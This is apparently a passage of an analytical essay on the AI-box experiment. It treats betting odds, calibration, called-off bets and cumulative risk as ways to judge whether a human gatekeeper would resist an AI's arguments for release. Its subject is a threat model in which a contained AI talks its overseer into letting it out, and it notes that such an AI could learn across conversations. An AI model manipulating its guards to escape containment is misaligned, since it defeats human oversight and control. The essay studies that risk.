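A gatekeeper's willingness to bet shows that he is confident, but it doesn't prove that his odds are sensible. In *Knowing with Certainty*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1977) asked people general-knowledge questions and had them state the odds that their answers were right. At odds of 1,000 to 1, about one answer in 1,000 should have been wrong, but between one in ten and one in five were. Even at a million to one, people got several answers in every hundred wrong. They trusted their odds enough to stake money on them.

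These error rates are not a reliable guide to how often gatekeepers would be wrong. General-knowledge questions can have obvious but wrong answers, and a few of those would greatly raise anyone's error rate at extreme odds. A gatekeeper also has partial control over the outcome he is predicting. That should make him more accurate, although the students who wrongly predicted that they would keep their phones had control over the outcome too.

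Later evidence from forecasting is more encouraging. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (2017), Don Moore, Swift and colleagues analysed three years of predictions by thousands of people about hundreds of world events. On average, forecasters were overconfident by only about 3 percentage points, and training combined with teamwork reduced this to about 1. But overconfidence was worst among the most confident forecasts.

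An error of 3 percentage points is minor for someone who is 70% sure. But if a gatekeeper puts his chance of giving in at 0.1% and the real figure is 3.1%, he has underestimated it about thirtyfold.

Forecasters in a long competition also see how their predictions turn out. Gillies recounts that de Finetti used to have his students state betting quotients on Italian football matches. He invited the porter to join in, who nearly always did best because he knew the most about football. A season has enough matches for that kind of knowledge to show in the results, but most gatekeepers play the game only once.

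One refusal barely helps us distinguish a very safe gatekeeper from a fairly risky one. Suppose we think, before he plays, that his chance of giving in is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%. After he refuses once, the probability that it is 10% drops only from 50% to 47%. About 30 refusals against similar opponents would bring it down to 4%. We could learn faster by pooling many gatekeepers who make the same forecast. If 100 people each put their chance of giving in at 1% and ten of them release the AI, the group was badly overconfident, even though we can't say which of the other 90 were right.

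### Betting on something one controls

Gillies's procedure fails when the person choosing *q* also decides whether the event happens. If a gatekeeper sets *q* at 1% and the psychologist gives him the side that pays on release, he can pay $100, open the box on purpose and collect $10,000. He should therefore be allowed to bet only on refusal, but then he knows his side in advance and has a reason to skew his odds in his own favor.

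Betting on refusal also changes the gatekeeper's behaviour, because he now loses money if he gives in. Suppose he would have a 5% chance of giving in with nothing at stake, but only a 0.5% chance with $10,000 at stake. He could then honestly offer odds of 100 to 1 and expect to profit. But those odds reflect his belief about what he would do with $10,000 to lose. Someone who reads them as a measure of his resistance to argument alone will underestimate his chance of giving in by a factor of ten.

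The $10,000 gives a gatekeeper a reason to refuse that the AI can't argue away. Even if he becomes convinced within the story that release would save lives, he still wants to keep his money. A real guard also has a great deal to lose, which is some reason to think the game with money is the more realistic one. But if he became convinced that release would save lives, he would lose his main reason to refuse, though he might still fear for his job.

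Would-be players noticed the problem years before the 2024 offers. In the LessWrong thread *AI Box Role Plays*, a user called lessdazed arranged games as the AI. Another user, who gave himself about a 20% chance of getting out as the AI, thought that large wagers at appropriate odds would distort the gatekeeper's motives. He would play only for up to 10 points of karma, which the site's readers award one another.

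Ramsey thought that people betting small sums might not bother to think, and the usual $20 meant nothing to Datawitch. Gillies suggests picking a sum too small to hurt the bettor financially but large enough to make him think seriously. That is often possible for one person, but it is harder when one player is much richer than the other, as with Datawitch and Ra.

One AI player ran a game without money and thought the prize unnecessary. *Gatekeeper Victory*, an account of that game, argues that both sides want to play well whether or not $10 is at stake. If that is right, the players could drop the money, and the gatekeeper could instead state a probability for others to score.

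Observers could also do the betting. A friend who knows the gatekeeper well can take either side without controlling the result, so Gillies's procedure works on the friend. The gatekeeper mustn't share in the winnings or know how much the friend has staked. A confident gatekeeper could instead bet on other people who have made the same claim. If he thinks they are much more likely to give in than he is, he will have to say what makes him different.

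### Who accepts the bet

A gatekeeper who offers anyone 10 to 1 odds will face self-selected opponents. The only people with a financial reason to accept are those who think they have more than a 9.1% chance of winning, and some of them will be right.

Suppose that 95% of possible opponents have a 0.1% chance of persuading him and the other 5%, who are practised, have a 20% chance. Against someone chosen at random, his risk is about 1.1%, so offering 10 to 1 looks very profitable. But if only the practised players accept, his risk is 20%, and he loses an average of $1,200 on each $10,000 bet, even though his belief about people in general was correct. He should therefore raise his estimate when someone accepts his offer.

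Nobody in the discussion accepted the 2024 offer, as its author had predicted, and there seems to be no public record of a later game on those terms. A second reader who offered $10,000 against $1,000 doesn't seem to have found an opponent either.

The lack of takers is weak evidence that nobody could have won, partly because the bet was a poor deal for anyone with only a modest chance. The offer's author wrote that people who gave themselves at least a 10% chance should accept. At exactly 10%, the AI player would gain $100 on average for hours of exhausting work, with a 90% chance of losing $1,000. Tuxedage once planned to charge $3,000 a game. A player who valued the work at that price would need a 36% chance of winning to make the smallest bet worthwhile. The largest bet would require only about 12%, but the player would have to be able to afford a $10,000 loss.

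Many suitable opponents may never have seen the offer. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us* describes a bet that someone did accept, though on a different question. Colbourn had kept a similar offer open on the social network X for about a year, but one participant in the discussion had learned of it only two months before.

People also turn down bets that they don't think test the disagreement. In a post on the economics website Econlib (2017), the writer declined a large bet about "ems", computer emulations of human brains. He saw little connection between the bet and his views on how people would treat ems, and doubted that survey answers would predict much about behaviour. An AI player could similarly believe that real guards are easy to persuade and still decline to face a gatekeeper with $10,000 to lose.

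Before two of his games, Tuxedage put his chances of winning at 85% and 90%. Anyone that confident in 2024 could have expected to gain over $80,000 from the largest bet. No such person is known to have come forward, which is still some evidence that few of them were left, though they may have missed the offer. One commenter who thought about how to win declined to compete because he expected to lose.

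An accepted offer may not produce a game either. A gatekeeper in *AI Box Role Plays* put the chance of any human persuading him at much less than 1%, and invited people to play against him for karma or money. One person accepted but never turned up. The gatekeeper reported repeatedly staying up until 2 a.m. over about two weeks to wait for him. If they had played after that, the gatekeeper might no longer have been rested, as the question requires.

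### A bet that is off if the gatekeeper is tired

None of these offers includes a condition about sleep or sobriety. A gatekeeper who makes one is betting on himself whatever state he is in, although he wants to express a belief about his rested, sober self.

A called-off bet separates the two. The players agree on a condition, and if it isn't met, they cancel the bet and take back their stakes. De Finetti (1937) used such bets in *La prévision* to define conditional probability, the probability of one thing given that another is true.

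Suppose the gatekeeper risks $10,000 to win $100, and the bet stands only if he passes a set of checks. Let *c* be the chance that he passes, and *r* the chance that he releases the AI if he does. His average gain in dollars is:

*c* × (100 × (1 − *r*) − 10,000 × *r*) = *c* × (100 − 10,100*r*)

This is zero when *r* is 1 in 101, whatever the value of *c*. The odds he should accept don't depend on how often he is tired, so the bet measures only what he believes about his rested self.

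The difficulty lies in writing conditions that neither player can exploit. The terms could look like this:

| Matter | Term | If he or the AI player fails to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep | A wrist monitor shows at least seven hours on the night before, and as an average over two weeks | Bet is off |
| Alertness | His reaction time before the game is close to his usual one | Bet is off |
| Alcohol and drugs | A breath test reads zero, and he has taken only medicines on an agreed list | Bet is off |
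| Threats and bribes | The AI player makes none outside the story | AI player loses |
| Taking part | The gatekeeper reads and answers every message, but needs no reason to refuse | Gatekeeper loses after one warning |
| Duration | Two hours by the judge's clock, with no extension | Judge ends the game |
| Release | The gatekeeper confirms to the judge that he is letting the AI out knowingly | No release |

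The judge checks sleep, alertness and sobriety before the first message, and nobody can dispute the results later. Otherwise a gatekeeper who felt himself weakening could claim he was too tired to continue and get his money back. He may also misjudge how tired he is. A gatekeeper who changed his mind the day before could get out of the bet by drinking a glass of wine, so the terms should charge him a fee if he causes the cancellation.

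A strict time limit makes the result easier to interpret but narrows the claim. Datawitch gave in after about four hours, so under these terms the same conversation would have counted as a refusal. Someone who believes he could hold out for a whole day should bet with a one-day limit.

The players also have to agree on what counts as taking part. In *AI Box Role Plays*, someone who wanted to play the AI asked for an opponent who would act like a real gatekeeper rather than try to win a game. The other person quoted the rule that allows simple refusal, and the two never played. Tuxedage had his own rules to stop gatekeepers from ignoring what the AI wrote. Either version is a reasonable test, but a gatekeeper may be far more confident about one than the other, so odds mean little until the players choose which rules to use.

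In the first game arranged in that thread, the players left the story vague. The gatekeeper, Normal_Anomaly, had said beforehand that he was more than 80% confident no human could get past him. The AI stayed in the box, but the gatekeeper's decision depended on facts about the story that nobody had fixed, and the players agreed to halve the wager from 50 karma to 25. He recommended that future players settle how the AI was made, how much it knows about its origins, and how likely the gatekeeper thinks it is to be friendly. He raised his confidence that no human could get past him to 85%, but admitted that he might well have lost if the game had been real.

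Public wagers on AI show how to be this precise. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt and Marcus staked $5,000 against $25,000 and stated the probability those odds imply, 16.67%. They defined a crash as at least two of three events, each a fall in a company's revenue below a stated figure. This definition makes it hard to dispute who won, even if people disagree about whether it captures what "crash" means.

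### From one rested conversation to a thousand shifts

A gatekeeper may be right about his rested self and still be a risky person to put in charge of the box. Suppose he works many shifts, with one conversation in each. On 5% of them he is impaired, and his chance of releasing the AI is then 10%. On the other 95%, it is 0.1%. These figures are invented. His overall chance on a randomly chosen shift is:

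(0.05 × 0.10) + (0.95 × 0.001) = 0.005 + 0.00095 = 0.00595

That is about 0.6%, six times the chance for a rested shift. Fair odds would be 999 to 1 on a rested shift but only about 167 to 1 on any given shift. If he offered 1,000 to 1 on every shift while believing the other figures, an opponent could combine bets so that he lost money whatever happened. Ramsey and de Finetti showed that this is possible whenever someone's odds break the rules of probability.

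About 84% of the risk (0.005 out of 0.00595) comes from the few shifts on which the gatekeeper is impaired. Halving the number of those shifts would cut the overall risk to about 0.35%, while making him twice as hard to persuade when rested would cut it only to about 0.55%.

This assumes that impairment makes release a hundred times more likely, far more than the experiments suggest. In the false-confession study, losing a night's sleep nearly tripled the share of students who signed at the first request. If impairment only tripled the gatekeeper's chance of releasing the AI, from 0.1% to 0.3%, his overall risk would be 0.11%, and about 86% of it would come from shifts when he was rested. Checking for tiredness would then do little good. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth for a gatekeeper who has promised himself to refuse.

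Even a tiny risk adds up over many conversations. If the chance of release is 0.1% each time and the conversations are independent, the chance of at least one release in 1,000 is:

1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.63

If the fair odds against a gatekeeper opening the box on a single evening are 999 to 1, he would more likely than not open it at some point in 1,000 evenings. After about 96 evenings, his total risk of opening it would exceed 9.1%, the break-even point for the 2024 offer.

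Independence is a strong assumption when the same person talks to the same AI. If the 0.1% means that one gatekeeper in 1,000 gives in at the first conversation and the other 999 never would, the risk is still 0.1% after 1,000 conversations. Practice might also turn refusal into a habit. But an AI that remembers earlier conversations can learn what nearly worked, which would push the risk above the 63% that independence implies. Independence is more plausible if 1,000 different gatekeepers each have one conversation, but their employer would need all of them to hold out.
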